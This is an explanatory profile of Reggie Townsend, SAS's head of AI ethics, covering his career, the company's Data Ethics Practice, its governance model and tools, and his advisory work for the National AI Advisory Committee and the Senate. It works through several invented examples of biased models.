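# Reggie Townsend: his career at SAS, the Data Ethics Practice and the National AI Advisory Committee

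## Education, early career and the move into AI ethics

Reggie Townsend is an American technology executive who leads the AI ethics work at SAS, a data analytics and AI software company based in Cary, North Carolina. He has held that role since 2021, when SAS formed its Data Ethics Practice team under his direction. In 2022 the US Department of Commerce named him to the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advises the president on AI. His full first name is Reginald, according to *Reginald Townsend*, a profile from NACD, an association of corporate directors.

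Townsend came to ethics from the commercial side of software. Before 2021 he arranged and delivered SAS projects for health care and drug companies, and he has argued ever since that a software company should treat ethics as part of its business. His career therefore shows fairly directly how and why SAS, a large vendor, took up the subject.

### What SAS sells

James Goodnight, John Sall and Tony Barr started SAS in 1976, building it around a North Carolina State University program called the "statistical analysis system". Goodnight was still chief executive when Townsend took up the ethics job. WRAL TechWire, a North Carolina business news site, put the company's revenue at $136,000 in its first year and well over $3 billion later, with more than 14,000 employees. SAS remains private.

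SAS sells software that helps organizations use their records to make decisions. A bank, for example, loads its history of past loans, and the software fits a statistical model to them. This model is a formula that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, based on facts about that person. The bank then uses it to decide whether to lend to new applicants. Fraud departments can use the same method to block payments, and hospitals can use it to find patients at risk. SAS's main platform, Viya, also lets customers keep and monitor models they wrote in other languages, such as Python and R, according to BigDATAwire's *Reggie Townsend Unpacks the SAS Approach to Responsible AI* (2023). Some of the largest US banks and hospitals are customers, according to Axios' *SAS' data ethics chief talks about keeping an ethical eye on AI* (2023), and government agencies buy the software too.

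Much of the difficulty in Townsend's job arises because SAS seldom makes the decisions that help or hurt people. In SiliconANGLE's *How SAS champions responsible AI with ethical, transparent innovation* (2025), he described loan and credit refusals as "decisions that our customers ultimately have to make", with SAS as an adviser.

### Degrees and first employers

Townsend has a bachelor's degree in electronics engineering and management from Southern Illinois University Carbondale and an MBA in technology management and marketing from the Illinois Institute of Technology, according to the Kenan Institute's *Dean's Speaker Series* (2025), an event page at the University of North Carolina. SAS's current biography, *Reggie Townsend*, adds the University of Chicago and calls him an "engineering, business and leadership alum" of the three institutions. The word order suggests that he studied leadership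 at Chicago, but SAS names no degree from there. Neither biography gives dates for his studies.

Townsend worked at Motorola, IBM and Sun Microsystems before SAS, according to the show notes of The Bridgecast, a business technology podcast that interviewed him in 2026. The notes give no dates or job titles. In April 2022, SAS credited him with more than 20 years in strategic planning, program management, consulting and business development, so he started work in about 2002 or earlier. Oracle bought Sun, a maker of servers and workstations, in 2010, so he almost certainly worked there before then. He therefore worked for at least thirteen years before joining SAS, but there is no account of what he did in that time. When a colleague asked about his background in 2021, he said he would "spare the long drawn out version of life before SAS".

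Representative David Price of North Carolina congratulated Townsend on his federal appointment in 2022 and praised his "career commitment to equity and oversight in the field of AI". But the career that Townsend and SAS have described in public includes no AI oversight before 2021. He may have done such work earlier. SAS lists AI among the topics of his two decades in business but doesn't say when or for whom he worked on it. Nearly all of these facts come from his employer or from speaker biographies. One of the more detailed biographies, SXSW's *Reggie Townsend*, carries a notice that participants supply the descriptions themselves.

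### Services and cloud work at SAS, 2015 to 2021

Townsend appears to have joined SAS in 2015, probably in the second half of the year. In late 2021 he said on The Health Pulse, SAS's health care podcast, that he had come "a little over six years ago". Podm8's episode list dates the audio of that episode, *Creating a Healthier World with Ethical AI*, to 8 December 2021, and SAS published the video on 13 December, which is why both dates are in circulation. According to The Bridgecast's 2026 notes, he joined eleven years earlier, which also gives 2015.

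He started in professional services, which installs a software company's products at customers' sites and gets them working, and he served life sciences organisations. On The Health Pulse, he described the work as crafting suitable deals, seeing that customers got "the right technology at the right time", and making sure that SAS's people turned up and did what they had promised. He then moved into cloud computing, where software runs on rented machines in a data centre, and worked on joining the cloud business to the services business.

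SXSW gives his title as Advisory Consulting Business Development Manager and adds managed services, in which the vendor runs the software for the customer. Business development means finding and shaping sales. Later biographies describe what seems to be the same period in grander terms. SAS now refers to "leadership roles in cloud, consulting and managed services", and the Kenan Institute says he guided health care organisations in using AI to "drive clinical insights". His own account from 2021, which is the plainest and the closest in time to the work, describes deals and delivery.

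By April 2022 he also sat on SAS's Diversity and Inclusion Action Board and on the leadership council of the SAS Black Initiatives Group, one of several employee-led groups the company sponsors. SAS does not say when he joined either, so it is hard to tell whether these roles led to the ethics job or followed from it. In 2021 he won the SAS CEO Award of Excellence, which SXSW calls the company's premier employee award, for exceptional work and for embodying the company's values. SXSW does not say which work earned him the award. The practice began that year, but the award could as easily have been for the cloud business.

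Townsend also performs improvised comedy with a team in Chicago. In BigDATAwire's *Meet Reggie Townsend, a 2023 Datanami Person to Watch* (2023), he said he took it up to force himself to be "a more immediate and responsive communicator". He had been doing it for almost eight years by then, so he must have started at about the time he joined SAS. He says he brought to work the habit of affirming the other person while still stating what he believes to be true, which is useful in a job that involves raising doubts about colleagues' products.

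### How the Data Ethics Practice came about

When The Health Pulse interviewed Townsend, the practice was so new that he described its scope as unsettled. The host, his SAS colleague Greg Horn, said Townsend had recently been "asked to lead the creation" of the team. Townsend attributed the decision to start it to "an increasing market need". Companies were getting into trouble over technology that people had used in ways its makers had not intended, he said, and SAS wanted to be more deliberate. He also said that starting an ethics team did not mean SAS had been unethical for the previous 45 years.

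When Horn asked for an example, Townsend declined to name companies but listed kinds of failure: hiring practices that had "gone upside down", discriminatory lending, questionable policing, and judgments in criminal sentencing. He thought these failures deserved their publicity but gave a lopsided picture, because nobody cheers for AI when a plane takes a well-chosen route and lands safely, or when a storm forecast helps people evacuate in time.

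In the same conversation, Townsend defined AI very broadly, to include everything from collecting data through statistical modelling and charts to the final decision. He allowed that a bank's cash machine could arguably count. Under this definition, the ethics team at SAS was responsible for nearly everything the company had ever sold, rather than the small part of its catalogue that used recent machine learning. He said the team was already going through the entire product portfolio.

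SAS's published summary of the episode gives only the market need as the reason for the practice. It mentions discriminatory hiring and lending only as examples of AI uses that attract attention, and it does not mention policing or sentencing. The link between the new team and those failures comes from Townsend.

Four years later, he gave a different account in Techzine's 2025 podcast interview, *AI without ethics will never truly serve humanity*. He said the idea came after "the racial reckoning in the US", meaning the protests and public argument about racism that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. People at SAS, "like a lot of folks", had begun to think differently about how AI would show up in the world, and that was "probably the genesis". He also gave an organisational reason. Staff in various places had been doing such work by intuition and under local direction,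 and SAS was centralising its business practices worldwide, so this work became one more thing to coordinate. He acknowledged that others at SAS had thought about responsible AI before him.

Townsend gave the 2021 account closer to the events, but on his employer's own podcast, where market need is the comfortable answer. The 2025 account is franker but relies on memory. The two overlap, because the 2021 answer cited hiring, lending, policing and sentencing, all fields in which racial discrimination is a familiar charge, although he did not offer race as the cause. They differ more on who took the first step. Horn's wording suggests that management had the idea and picked Townsend to carry it out. In 2025 Townsend said that his "small team at the time" had organized the effort and built the business case. Perhaps the team made its pitch and management then asked its leader to go ahead. Townsend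 did not say what the business case contained or which executive approved it.

In interviews, Townsend has made a commercial argument for data ethics. On The Health Pulse he contrasted the Data Ethics Practice with Data for Good, SAS's programme of volunteer projects. He described Data for Good as philanthropy and said the practice put ethics into the company's commercial business, where one does the right thing "because it's also in your economic best interest". In his 2023 interview with BigDATAwire he pointed to the financial and reputational damage that discrimination or an invasion of privacy can do to a company. He also told Techzine that no one adopts a technology they distrust, so the whole industry's hopes for AI depend on closing what he called the trust gap.

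Techzine's interviewer objected that all this assumed companies build AI to benefit people rather than themselves. Townsend called that view a bit cynical and replied that a firm acting purely in its own interest has a limited market, since no one buys what does not serve them. His argument works well enough when the buyer is also the person at risk, but that is usually not the case in SAS's business. The bank buys the software, while the applicant it turns down never chose SAS and may never have heard of it. A wrongful refusal harms SAS only if a court, a regulator or a newspaper notices. Townsend told SiliconANGLE that he addresses this by pressing customers to ask who is most vulnerable when they make a loan decision or decline someone's credit. This is sensible advice, but its effect depends on whether the bank follows it.

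### Groceries and health data

Townsend's account of his childhood in Chicago, given on The Health Pulse, is the clearest sign of what he personally brought to the job. Horn had asked for his thoughts on an earlier guest, Dr. Winn of the Massey Cancer Center, who had talked about the medical habit of associating certain diseases with race. Townsend said he had grown up in a food desert, a neighbourhood with few places to buy fresh food, though he did not know it then. His grandmother would announce a trip to a neighbouring town, where white people lived, because the produce was better. Nearer home, grocery stores were rare and the meat was sometimes doubtful, but many places sold fried food and liquor.

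Townsend thought it absurd to ask whether poor people simply like fried food, and said scholars had shown that the pattern was a matter of design. He reasoned that people without transport eat what is nearby, and if that food is fatty, their cholesterol rises. A data set that records their illnesses and race but leaves out which shops are nearby will make it look as though Black people are naturally more prone to high blood pressure and diabetes. An AI system programmed with such data will repeat the mistake in its decisions.

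Statisticians call this confounding. In an invented example, 40 per cent of people in neighbourhoods with poor groceries have high blood pressure, compared with 25 per cent of people elsewhere, whatever their race. In a hospital's records, 80 per cent of Black patients and 20 per cent of white patients live in neighbourhoods with poor groceries. The overall rate is then 37 per cent for Black patients (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 25) and 28 per cent for white patients (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 25). A model trained on data that includes race but not access to groceries will attribute the nine-point gap to race, which has no effect in this example. It will estimate the risk for a Black patient with a good supermarket nearby at 37 per cent, when the true figure is 25. It will estimate the risk for a white patient in a neighbourhood with poor groceries at 28 per cent instead of 40, and he may miss a check-up that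 he needs. The model's average for each racial group is still accurate, so a test that compared only those averages would not reveal the errors.

The point about data is sound, but the medical argument, which Townsend made in conversation, goes further than his story supports. He asked himself whether African Americans are more conditioned for hypertension or diabetes, answered "No", and said that the rates go down when people get better food. He cited no study. Both illnesses have several causes, including income and access to doctors, and a memory of one neighbourhood cannot show how much of the difference is due to groceries. In its summary of the episode, SAS nonetheless states as fact that people in such communities have poorer health because of the food supply. A notice below the summary says that the presenters' opinions are not the company's.

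He proposed supplying the facts and historical context, and teaching the technology to look for them. In its summary, SAS promises that this will deliver decisions "free of bias". Townsend was more guarded by 2023, when he told Axios that "we'll never strip bias from data because the data comes from humans". In the invented hospital, the fix would be to add a column recording what kind of food each patient can buy close to home, which would reduce the effect of race in the model to zero. But software can't add that column if the hospital never collected the information, and nobody would think to ask for it without first suspecting that groceries matter.

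## What the Data Ethics Practice does

The Data Ethics Practice began by asking questions of this kind about SAS's own products. In late 2021 Townsend said on The Health Pulse that his team was asking how each product reflected inclusivity, transparency and the company's other principles. When Horn asked how he would measure success, Townsend replied that some of this was "still being defined", according to SAS's transcript. SAS does not appear to have published the review's findings.

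### Six principles and a rule of thumb

*Responsible Innovation*, a page on SAS's website, gives a one-line definition of each of the company's six principles. Human-centricity means promoting well-being, equity and people's power to make their own choices. Inclusivity means making products accessible and drawing on people with different experiences. Accountability means looking for harmful effects in advance and reducing them. Transparency means explaining a product's purpose, its risks and how it reaches decisions. Robustness means that products work reliably and safely for as long as they are in use. The sixth principle, privacy and security, means protecting personal data.

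Townsend conceded to BigDATAwire in 2023 that other organisations use much of the same language, and said the difference was how a company's culture put the principles into practice. Principles this general can also conflict. In the invented hospital, adding a column on nearby food shops would serve equity, but the hospital would have to record more about where its patients live, which would reduce their privacy.

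For such cases, Townsend told his team to start with the people most vulnerable to a decision, reasoning that if they are all right, everyone else generally will be too. This rule suits a vendor whose buyers are seldom the people at risk. It helps less when the interests of two vulnerable groups conflict. For example, a bank that blocks more suspicious payments will protect some elderly customers from fraud but also delay rent payments from people with no savings.

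### Growth from 2022

In May 2022 SAS publicly launched what it called a responsible innovation initiative, which the practice would guide. It described the practice as a team that works across departments and said it would "counsel and coordinate" with research and development. BigDATAwire dates the principles to about this time, but Townsend had already listed all six on the podcast, so the launch probably formalized principles the team was already using.

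Axios called Townsend a director when it interviewed him on 7 March 2023, and by 19 May BigDATAwire was calling him a vice president. He was promoted between those dates, unless the title Axios used was out of date.

By then the practice was developing training for all SAS employees. The course starts with the principles and then has employees work through cases from their own jobs. Townsend's example was a salesperson deciding what to tell a customer about a product's capabilities, and why. He wanted staff to notice ethical risks while a deal was still under discussion, and he preferred having them argue over hard cases to giving them instructions. SAS has since added "plays", guides to using AI responsibly in a particular job, such as writing software, producing marketing copy or recruiting. Townsend described them in a 2026 interview with CIO&Leader, *AI Governance Is Not a Policy Exercise.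 It Is a Leadership Test*. He also said that SAS was still putting its principles into practice, and doubted that any organisation had fully done so. He gave no figures on how many employees had taken the training or what they did differently afterwards.

In 2023 the practice also took over the Data for Good team from SAS's marketing department. Two years earlier, Townsend had been careful to separate that volunteer work from his own commercial remit. BigDATAwire reported that the team mostly tells stories about data that benefits people. It also runs an internal website, Project Marketplace, where employees can offer their skills to projects outside their normal jobs, such as helping a town improve its services. In one project, volunteers labelled data to help identify sea turtles in the Galápagos Islands. Townsend said the marketplace also helped SAS keep its staff.

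The transfer gave the ethics team some of the company's publicity work. A biography of Townsend on Ingeniøren's 2024 speaker page *Philip Jones* lists "thought leadership" as one of the practice's main activities, alongside product strategy and advisory services. The practice is now part of a larger organisation that he runs.

### The four-part governance model

SAS calls its AI governance model the QUAD, after its four parts: oversight, operations, compliance and culture. On its website, the company uses the model to describe how it controls its own products. In interviews, Townsend offers the same four parts, with a different emphasis, to any organisation adopting AI.

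A committee of senior people from different departments is responsible for oversight. At SAS, it checks that the AI the company sells and uses follows the principles, and it advises leadership on sales, consulting work, product development and purchases that involve AI. Townsend said on The Bridgecast that oversight should also include deciding who is accountable for an AI system's decisions and how fast the organisation allows change. He told CIO&Leader that a committee that sees every department's plans can also save money, because it may notice, for example, that marketing has already built something finance could use.

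At SAS, operations means turning what customers want into products that can sell, fit the rest of the catalogue, comply with the law and follow the principles. For other organisations, Townsend uses the term to mean redesigning everyday work. He thinks a large company more than about five years old can't simply add AI to its existing processes, because the data may be messy or inaccessible and the steps were designed around people. He gave the example of SAS itself, which had just overhauled its financial system at great expense and would have to think hard about whether to add AI to it.

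Compliance, which Townsend sometimes calls regulation, involves auditing products against the principles to find problems to fix before release. It covers legal duties and voluntary standards. As part of compliance, he also has organisations decide how much risk they will accept, since an action can be legal and still unethical.

Culture concerns how people behave when nobody is checking, and it includes SAS's training. Townsend wants leaders to tell employees plainly if AI is going to replace them, and to teach the rest how to use it. He said "something like 70%" of employees work with AI without adequate training, but did not name a source.

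A hypothetical request shows how the parts might work together. A city asks SAS for a model that predicts which households are cheating on housing benefit, so inspectors can visit them first. The oversight committee could start with the three questions Townsend recommends: what the system is for, how far the customer will take it, and for whom it might fail. The model might wrongly flag an honest family, which could then lose its rent money. The committee therefore advises SAS to take the contract only if the city agrees not to stop a payment before an inspector has visited. Compliance staff check whether the city may lawfully combine the records it wants to use, and plan to have the model audited before it goes live.

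Operations staff then look at the data. In each of the city's two districts, 10,000 households receive benefits and 3 per cent of them are cheating. Inspectors have visited 1,000 randomly chosen households in the north and found 30 cheats. In the south they have visited only 100 and found 3. If the model treats every unvisited household as honest, it will rate northern households ten times as risky as southern ones (30 in 10,000 against 3 in 10,000). Inspectors will then return to the north and find more cheats there, which will seem to confirm the prediction. The developers can avoid this by training the model only on the households that inspectors visited, where the rate is 3 per cent in both districts.

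Culture matters at both SAS and the city. A SAS consultant has to be willing to ask about past inspections even when the city would rather discuss the price, and the inspectors have to treat a high score as a reason to visit, not as proof of fraud. But if the city refuses to wait for a visit before stopping payments, the governance model does not guarantee that SAS will walk away, because by SAS's own description the oversight committee only advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

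### Tools for customers

SAS Viya turns some of these checks into software. A model card briefly summarizes a model's accuracy, its fairness to different groups, the reasons for its predictions and any decline in its performance. According to Techzine, SAS compares the card to a nutrition label because a manager who can't read the code can still read the card. Townsend has also called for model cards to become a public standard. BigDATAwire listed them among Viya's features in May 2023, but SAS was still developing them that September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Navigating the AI frontier* (2023). Customers therefore probably could not yet use them in May.

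Viya also checks for bias, and SAS helps customers find variables in their data that could lead to biased decisions. A postcode, for example, can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Monitoring detects drift, which is when a model becomes less accurate because the world has changed. A loan model fitted when interest rates were low will overestimate how many borrowers can repay after rates rise. Monitoring software compares the model's predictions with actual repayments and warns the bank when the gap grows.

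Townsend told Axios that nobody can remove bias from data entirely, and the bias checks reflect that view. He told CIO&Leader that technologists should flag bias rather than try to eliminate it. He considers some bias desirable, because medical treatments, for example, should take account of the different biological needs of women and men. That example stretches the word, since most people who worry about biased AI mean unfair treatment, and a doctor who considers a patient's sex because it affects the treatment is using relevant information. Techzine reports a clearer version of his point, which separates harmful bias from "purposeful representation". He is also wary of filling gaps in data with synthetic records, which software generates to resemble real ones. They can help when a clinical trial lacks patients with a rare condition, but a system that learns too much from its own output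 may develop new biases.

Townsend thinks how often a company tests its AI should depend on what it uses the AI for. He told CIO&Leader that banks should test their loan models routinely and hospitals should test even more often, while a construction company may not need to. By his own reasoning, though, the decision matters more than the industry, because a construction company that uses AI to sort job applications can discriminate as easily as a bank.

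TechRepublic's *Ethical AI 'Begins With Responsible Innovators and AI Governance,' Says SAS Exec* reports that SAS also offers its users a free AI Governance Map, which rates how well developed an organisation's governance is in four areas. Its newest governance product is AI Navigator, which SAS announced as available on 5 October 2026. Customers use it to keep an inventory of the AI in their organisation, including systems from other vendors. Each entry links a use of AI, such as a chatbot that answers customers' questions, to the underlying model, the person responsible and the rules that apply. SAS says the product will alert customers to missing documents and let employees look up which AI tools their employer permits. It is meant to reduce "shadow AI", the use of tools that an employer has not approved.

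Customers can also load policy packs, which are ready-made guidelines, risk categories and questions from partners such as the consulting firm Protiviti. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *SAS launches AI Navigator for enterprise governance* that new and existing SAS customers get the product free for six months. Erasmus University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which already works with SAS on ethical AI in health care, tested it early. Michel van Genderen, a doctor there, called it "a promising foundation".

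AI Navigator helps an organisation see what AI it has, but people still have to decide what is acceptable. SAS says the product does not guarantee compliance with any law. The German technology site heise online noted in *SAS: AI Navigator to organize AI usage in companies* that governance also requires legal interpretation and knowledge of the industry and of local regulators.

It is unclear how much of this Townsend's team did. SAS credits the practice with advising its developers, and his 2024 biography mentions product strategy, but neither says the team designed or built any of these tools. Townsend appears as a spokesman in the coverage of AI Navigator.

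### Whether ethics serves the business

Townsend has argued since 2021 that ethical conduct is in SAS's economic interest. On a podcast hosted by Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, he discussed how people trust a brand more, and buy more from it, when they think it uses AI ethically, and how trustworthy AI helps a company recruit and keep employees. In ITPro's *Public trust has become the new currency for AI innovation*, he warned that companies without AI governance risk regulatory penalties and may fall behind competitors. When SAS previewed AI Navigator in April 2026, he called governance "a growth driver".

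SAS supports this with research it conducted with the analyst firm IDC. Lagonsin writes that organisations with strong trust management were 15 times more likely to report strong returns on their AI investment. SAS sells governance software, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The finding also does not show that managing trust well causes higher returns, because companies that are well run in general may be good at both.

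Townsend's claims have also become bolder. "Governance does slow us down", he said in SiliconANGLE's *Unlocking the power of AI while safeguarding personal data sovereignty* (2023), and he defended the delay by comparing it to speed limits on roads. In 2026 he told CIO&Leader that governance speeds innovation up because it gives people direction. Both can be true if a review delays one project but settles rules that teams would otherwise argue about on the next ten. His earlier answer is still more useful for judging an ethics team, because in it he acknowledges a drawback.

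A company needs an ethics team mainly for decisions where ethics and profit conflict, and critics doubt that ethics can win when they do. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes "ethics-washing" as the use of ethics to improve a company's reputation without limiting what it does. A vendor like SAS has an extra reason to emphasise ethics, because its ethics chief is promoting its products whenever he tells customers that they need AI governance. Townsend himself told CIO&Leader that people who talk about putting responsible AI into practice often want to tell others what to do rather than change their own organisation.

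In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied what such teams could do by interviewing 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms. Colleagues were usually friendly, but the ethics workers had no authority to require changes before a product launch. They relied on persuasion, and those who pushed hard risked their careers. One former ethics worker complained that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Another interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Townsend's commercial language may serve the same purpose inside SAS. He is also a vice president, the kind of ally those teams lacked, but his rank does not give him a veto.

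Conditions have partly improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. From about 2023 the studies describe more dedicated jobs, more routine fairness testing and better documentation. But more than 120 of the 161 mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that competition weakens ethics teams at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft even while the teams formally remain in place. Its evidence is weaker because it relies on company documents and public reports, which seldom show how internal disagreements were resolved.

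In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners compared several early ideas for AI products and rejected some of them mainly on ethical grounds. Dropping an idea is easier at that stage because nobody has built anything or promised it to a customer. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed likewise had better experiences when product teams consulted them early. SAS says its principles apply from the first idea onwards, which is the right time to start if its developers consult the practice then.

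Deng and colleagues' review partly supports Townsend's commercial argument. Teams put more effort into responsible AI when customers asked for it, and the threat of regulation was a powerful way to persuade management. Both pressures should be strong at SAS, whose bank and hospital customers answer to regulators and have to explain their decisions. SAS is also privately held, so it has less reason to rush out products to please investors, a pressure that Ali and colleagues found elsewhere. But according to several studies in the review, relying too heavily on profit turns the work into a branding exercise, and some companies act ethically only where it suits their business. The claim that ethics pays is therefore most believable where a buyer or regulator insists on ethical conduct, and weakest where neither the city nor the law protects people like the wrongly suspected family in the benefit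 example.

The best evidence that the practice can restrain SAS would be a sale it stopped or a product it changed at some cost to the company. Townsend told Axios in 2023 that SAS needed some way to weigh the legal, financial and reputational risks before agreeing to a customer's request, but he did not say that SAS had ever refused one. Neither Townsend in his interviews nor SAS in its descriptions of the practice gives an example of such a sale or product change. Confidentiality could explain why they do not mention a stopped sale, but it would not prevent SAS from describing a change to its own software.

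No independent assessment of the practice was found. Chartis Research, which rates risk technology, named SAS a category leader in AI governance, but it was assessing the software SAS sells.

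## Advice to the US government: the National AI Advisory Committee and the Senate forum

Townsend's role in Washington, like his role at SAS, was only advisory. Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* requires the Secretary of Commerce to set up the committee and appoint its members. They advise the president and the White House office that coordinates federal AI work. Their subjects include American competitiveness, worker retraining and legal rights.

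The committee has no power to make rules or spend money on programmes. It works "solely as an advisory body" under the *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that runs the meetings. Under its terms, members receive travel expenses but no pay, and the secretary can remove them at will. Subcommittees cannot advise the government directly, because the full committee has to debate and agree their proposals first.

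The U.S. Department of Commerce named the committee's first 27 members in April 2022. Axios' *Biden administration takes step forward on AI policy* (2022) called this the administration's first substantive step on AI. Twelve members worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic, and seven for universities. Most of the others came from nonprofits. Members had three-year terms, which the commerce secretary could renew once. They first met on 4 May 2022, in a session the public could watch online.

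Miriam Vogel, the committee's chair, also heads EqualAI, a nonprofit founded to reduce bias in AI. EqualAI had invited Townsend to join its board shortly before he was appointed to the committee, so he came to help oversee an organisation that the committee's chair ran. The connection was public, and SAS announced both of his posts in the same press release. In April 2024, Vogel and Townsend discussed the committee's work in a joint interview with SiliconANGLE (2024) at a SAS conference.

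In an interview with Weldon (2022), *U.S. Seeks Expert Insights on Artificial Intelligence*, Townsend said he brought to the committee an "appreciation of what marginalization looks like in our nation", which he could connect to technology, and an ability to communicate. He thought the government could measure the risk of discrimination and reduce some of it, but he did not expect it to eliminate the risk.

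In an August 2023 BigDATAwire interview, he said he sat on two subcommittees. One, on workforce readiness, was studying what citizens would need in an AI-driven economy. The other was preparing advice on how the government could use AI to benefit citizens. The committee had reorganised by then, and neither subcommittee's name appears in the list of new focus areas that NIST published in June, though the list does include work, education and AI procurement. He may have given the interview before the change, so it is unclear which of the later groups he joined.

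### AI literacy and the committee's other proposals

The committee published its first report in May 2023 and followed it with shorter recommendations, which NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists by title. Two of them, from October 2023 and May 2024, concerned how agencies buy AI. Others proposed a campaign on lifelong careers with AI and a "second chance" programme for skills. Townsend's public arguments are closest to NAIAC's *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023), published that November.

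The committee used "AI literacy" to mean a basic understanding of AI's benefits and risks and of how it affects daily life. It proposed a national campaign by government, companies and nonprofits, with priority for students, workers, underrepresented communities and adults whose jobs AI was most likely to displace. Local nonprofits would do much of the teaching, companies would contribute voluntarily, and federal agencies would open some existing grants to AI literacy projects. The committee also wanted professional associations to include AI literacy in licensing for doctors, lawyers and social workers, and it wanted public libraries and museums to reach people outside formal education.

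To show the need for the campaign, NAIAC cited surveys in which only 30 per cent of Americans could correctly identify common uses of AI. About 15 per cent of Black and 23 per cent of Hispanic Americans were highly aware of AI in their lives, compared with 34 per cent of white and 40 per cent of Asian Americans. One household in five had no home internet access, so the campaign could not rely on a website.

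The committee also suggested that ignorance was one cause of growing public worry about AI, and pointed to research in which people who understood AI better viewed it more favourably. But people who already like technology may be more likely to learn about it, and learning more would not remove every worry. A borrower who discovers how a lender's model uses her postcode may trust the lender less. AI literacy is also of little use to someone contesting a refusal if she doesn't know that software was involved. Representatives of disabled people told the committee in a briefing that people need help finding out whether an AI system has made a decision about them.

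The committee did not name the members who drafted these proposals, but Townsend's colleagues appear to have helped. It thanked Sterlina Smith and Kristi Boyd for research and support, and noted that outside contributors had worked under a member's supervision. Several links in the document contain a SAS email address for Smith, and Townsend was the committee's only member from SAS. His statement to the Senate that month also shares several sentences with the document, almost word for word. He therefore probably contributed to the proposals, though he was not their only advocate. When the committee called for a literacy campaign again in January 2025, Susan Gonzales, who runs the nonprofit AIandYou, led that recommendation.

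NAIAC (2024) listed eight of its ideas that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had put into effect. They included chief AI officers to coordinate each agency's use of AI, wider federal use of NIST's guidance on AI risk, and shared computing resources for researchers. The committee was assessing its own influence, and the White House may have got some of these ideas from other sources. The list does not include a national literacy campaign, a proposal the committee published only after Biden had signed the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

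### Questions about police use of AI

NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024), from 22 February, show Townsend's own contribution most clearly. Federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, but they could leave out common commercial products and sensitive police work. The committee's law enforcement subcommittee wanted to narrow both exceptions. For example, an agency that bought an off-the-shelf face-matching program would no longer be able to omit it just because the product was widely available. The subcommittee also wanted agencies to publish rules for their use of high-risk tools.

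Townsend asked whether narrowing the exception for sensitive work might hamper investigators by revealing what their AI could do. Subcommittee members answered that the inventories contain very little detail and that agencies had no standard criteria for claiming the exception. He and everyone else who voted then approved the change, subject to edits. He was also one of seven members who approved the proposal on commercial products as written, while eleven asked for edits.

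He also observed that the three proposals reinforced one another, and the committee agreed to consider how to persuade the government to adopt them together. This mattered because members had also decided at the meeting that agencies should have to publish their rules for a tool only if the tool belonged in the inventory. If the government adopted that proposal alone and left the exceptions broad, agencies could keep many of their rules private.

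### The end of his term

Townsend's membership most likely ended in April 2025. David Danks, who joined in the same group, began a three-year term on 15 April 2022, according to UC San Diego (2022). The secretary could have reappointed Townsend, but his biography on SAS's blog describes his service as past. Vogel's D.C. Bar biography, *Miriam Vogel*, likewise describes her time as chair as past. AI Magazine's *Meet the Experts* (2026) still described Townsend as a current member in February 2026, but its reference to his "over 20 years of experience in strategic planning" closely matches SAS's 2022 press release, so the magazine may have reused an old biography.

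In its last well-documented act, on 28 January 2025, the committee approved a draft report for the new Trump administration, as Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) records. The report had ten priorities, including more money for NIST's AI Safety Institute and help for workers AI might displace. Gonzales told the meeting that the literacy campaign was meant "simply to raise curiosity and hopefully to lower fear", according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025).

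The committee still exists in law. In April 2025, NIST's *Request for Nominations for Members* (2025) invited candidates for it and other bodies, and in a later call NIST said members might be asked about Trump's AI Action Plan. The committee's charter runs until September 2028 and calls for at least two meetings a year. But when NIST updated its page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* on 22 July 2026, the committee had no meetings scheduled, and NIST gave out members' names only on request. Some members may remain from September 2024, when the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed four more. It is unclear whether they are doing any work.

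### What he told the Senate

On 1 November 2023 Townsend took part in an AI Insight Forum, one of a series of meetings at which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues heard from outside experts. *Written Statement of Reggie Townsend* (2023) identifies him as a SAS vice president and does not mention the advisory committee.

He began with AI literacy, writing that AI should be "done for us" rather than "done to us" and that only an educated public could tell the difference. He said people need a basic grasp of AI, like the one they have of electricity. They should know how they produce data, how companies collect it and feed it into models, and why they should not assume that a computer is more accurate than a person. Biden's order, signed two days earlier, dealt with AI literacy among federal employees. Townsend wanted to extend the effort to all workers and to people without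 jobs, since AI evaluates and influences them too.

His second subject was who gets to build AI. He thought most developers meant well but that teams with narrow experience still caused harm, and he asked the industry to value what people contribute as much as what they consume. He proposed consulting a varied group of specialists before using AI in health, finance or law enforcement. He also asked for federal funding for the National AI Research Resource, which would give more researchers access to computing power and data, and for better routes into AI work for people without technical training. These proposals could reveal problems earlier, but they would not by themselves give the people consulted the power to stop a project, and Townsend did not ask for that.

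Finally, he wanted standards that would let people "trust but verify". Developers should be able to detect bias, explain a model's decisions and keep records that an auditor can follow. They should also keep monitoring the model after its release. He recommended model cards as the equivalent of nutrition labels on food.

Food labels are useful partly because regulators decide what they have to include, and model cards need similar rules. Suppose a card accurately reports that a hiring model correctly assesses 90 per cent of 10,000 applicants. The model could be correct for 95 per cent of the 9,000 applicants in the largest group (8,550 people) but only 45 per cent of the other 1,000 (450 people). To expose this problem, a standard would have to require separate results for each group. Townsend asked for standards that covered the data, the people involved and the intended audience, but he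 left open which measurements developers should publish and whether the law should compel them to do so.

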